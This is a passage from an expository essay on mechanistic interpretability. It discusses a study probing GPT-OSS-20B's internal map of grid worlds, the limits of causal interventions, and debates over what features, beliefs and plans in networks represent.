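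*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) warns against treating behaviour and mechanism as rival sources of evidence. Researchers measure the effect of an intervention by watching what the system does, and unusual errors can suggest which algorithm it uses. The revaluation tests, for example, distinguish all but two of the maze agents without anyone looking inside them. So the table contrasts what each description claims, and evidence from behaviour can bear on both.

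### A language model's map of a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of evidence on the same agent. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that reasons in text before it answers, to move through a grid to a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time.

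The behavioural tests compared the model's moves with the best possible ones. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked its way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, but a second, weaker goal of collecting keys would explain its behaviour equally well.

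They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A small neural network probe identified up to 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on grids of the same size. The decoded maps usually placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions but showed the walls poorly.

The researchers used these maps to test whether a bad move was reasonable given the model's apparent representation of its environment. They computed the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's moves.

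| Density of walls | Moves that were optimal on the true grid | Moves that were optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 (a maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The model's behaviour matches its representation of the grid to a fair extent. Across all grids, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map, and on average the map accounts for 57.9% of its mistakes. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

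The table also gives reasons for caution. The true grid generally predicts the model's moves better than the decoded map of its supposed beliefs does. The decoded map explains the smallest share of mistakes in mazes, where mistakes are most common. It would explain some mistakes by chance, because in an open area two of the four possible moves are often equally good. When the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps fitted more moves than the true grid did, but extra candidates also make it easier for a move to count as optimal.

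Probes could also decode part of the model's plans from its activations. A probe that read the activations after reasoning predicted the next move correctly 66.49% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning. Activations from before reasoning were better for predicting all of the next five moves correctly, at 7.3%. Random guessing would achieve this about 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat because consecutive moves in a grid are often the same. The accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards. One interpretation is that reasoning replaces a rough picture of the grid with information about what to do next.

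Arghal and colleagues did not show that their model uses the decoded map to choose its moves, the step that made the Sokoban study persuasive. When they replaced activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and then only at the tokens for the grid itself or just before the move. The decoded map may therefore be a by-product that the model does not use, or the model may store the same information in many layers, so that changing one has little effect. Li and colleagues expect such duplication in transformers, the networks behind most language models, because each layer adds to a record that later layers can use.

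### When mechanistic claims need interpretation too

A simple version of the same problem can occur in the maze. Suppose the agent has two copies of its memory cell and takes the left-hand door if either is 1. In room L both are 1, so a researcher who changes one copy to 0 will see no effect and may conclude that the agent does not use it. The result would be the same if the agent read only the other copy. Changing that first copy to 1 in room R, where both are 0, would show that the agent does use it. Interventions can distinguish two possible circuits only if the researcher tries one that would affect their behaviour differently.

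Researchers also have to decide how to divide a network into parts. Sparse autoencoders, for example, give more or finer features depending on their settings. Many researchers treat this as a sign that they have not yet found the true features, but Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct set. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real mechanism, and the best level depends on what they want to explain or control. This comparison is convincing for descriptions that differ only in their level of detail, but it does not help when two descriptions conflict, for example over whether a circuit ever computes that the second pair of items matches.

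A researcher who knows exactly what a part of the network does must still decide what to call it. Williams and colleagues note that people use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction among its activations, and for what it is supposed to represent, such as a curve in an image. Researchers can learn what the direction does by intervening on it, but they need a theory of content to say what it represents, which brings back the disputes about representation.

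Research on lying illustrates the risk. In 2023, researchers trained probes to detect whether a statement was true from a language model's activations, and called the result the model's internal belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes did not generalise well, and argued that a state is a belief only if the system uses it in the right way. Other researchers then built better datasets and tested what changing the activations did.

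Calling the Sokoban arrows a "plan" needs the same scrutiny, because Bush and colleagues also describe them as predictions of what the agent will do. The probes learned their labels from the agent's later behaviour, which would match the arrows whether they were an accurate forecast or an intention that the agent carried out. The interventions favour intention, because when the researchers changed the arrows, the agent usually changed its route to fit them. If the arrows were only a forecast, the agent would have kept to its original route and the changed forecast would have been wrong. But the arrows also seem to change when a route is blocked, so they respond to the board as well as directing the agent's moves.
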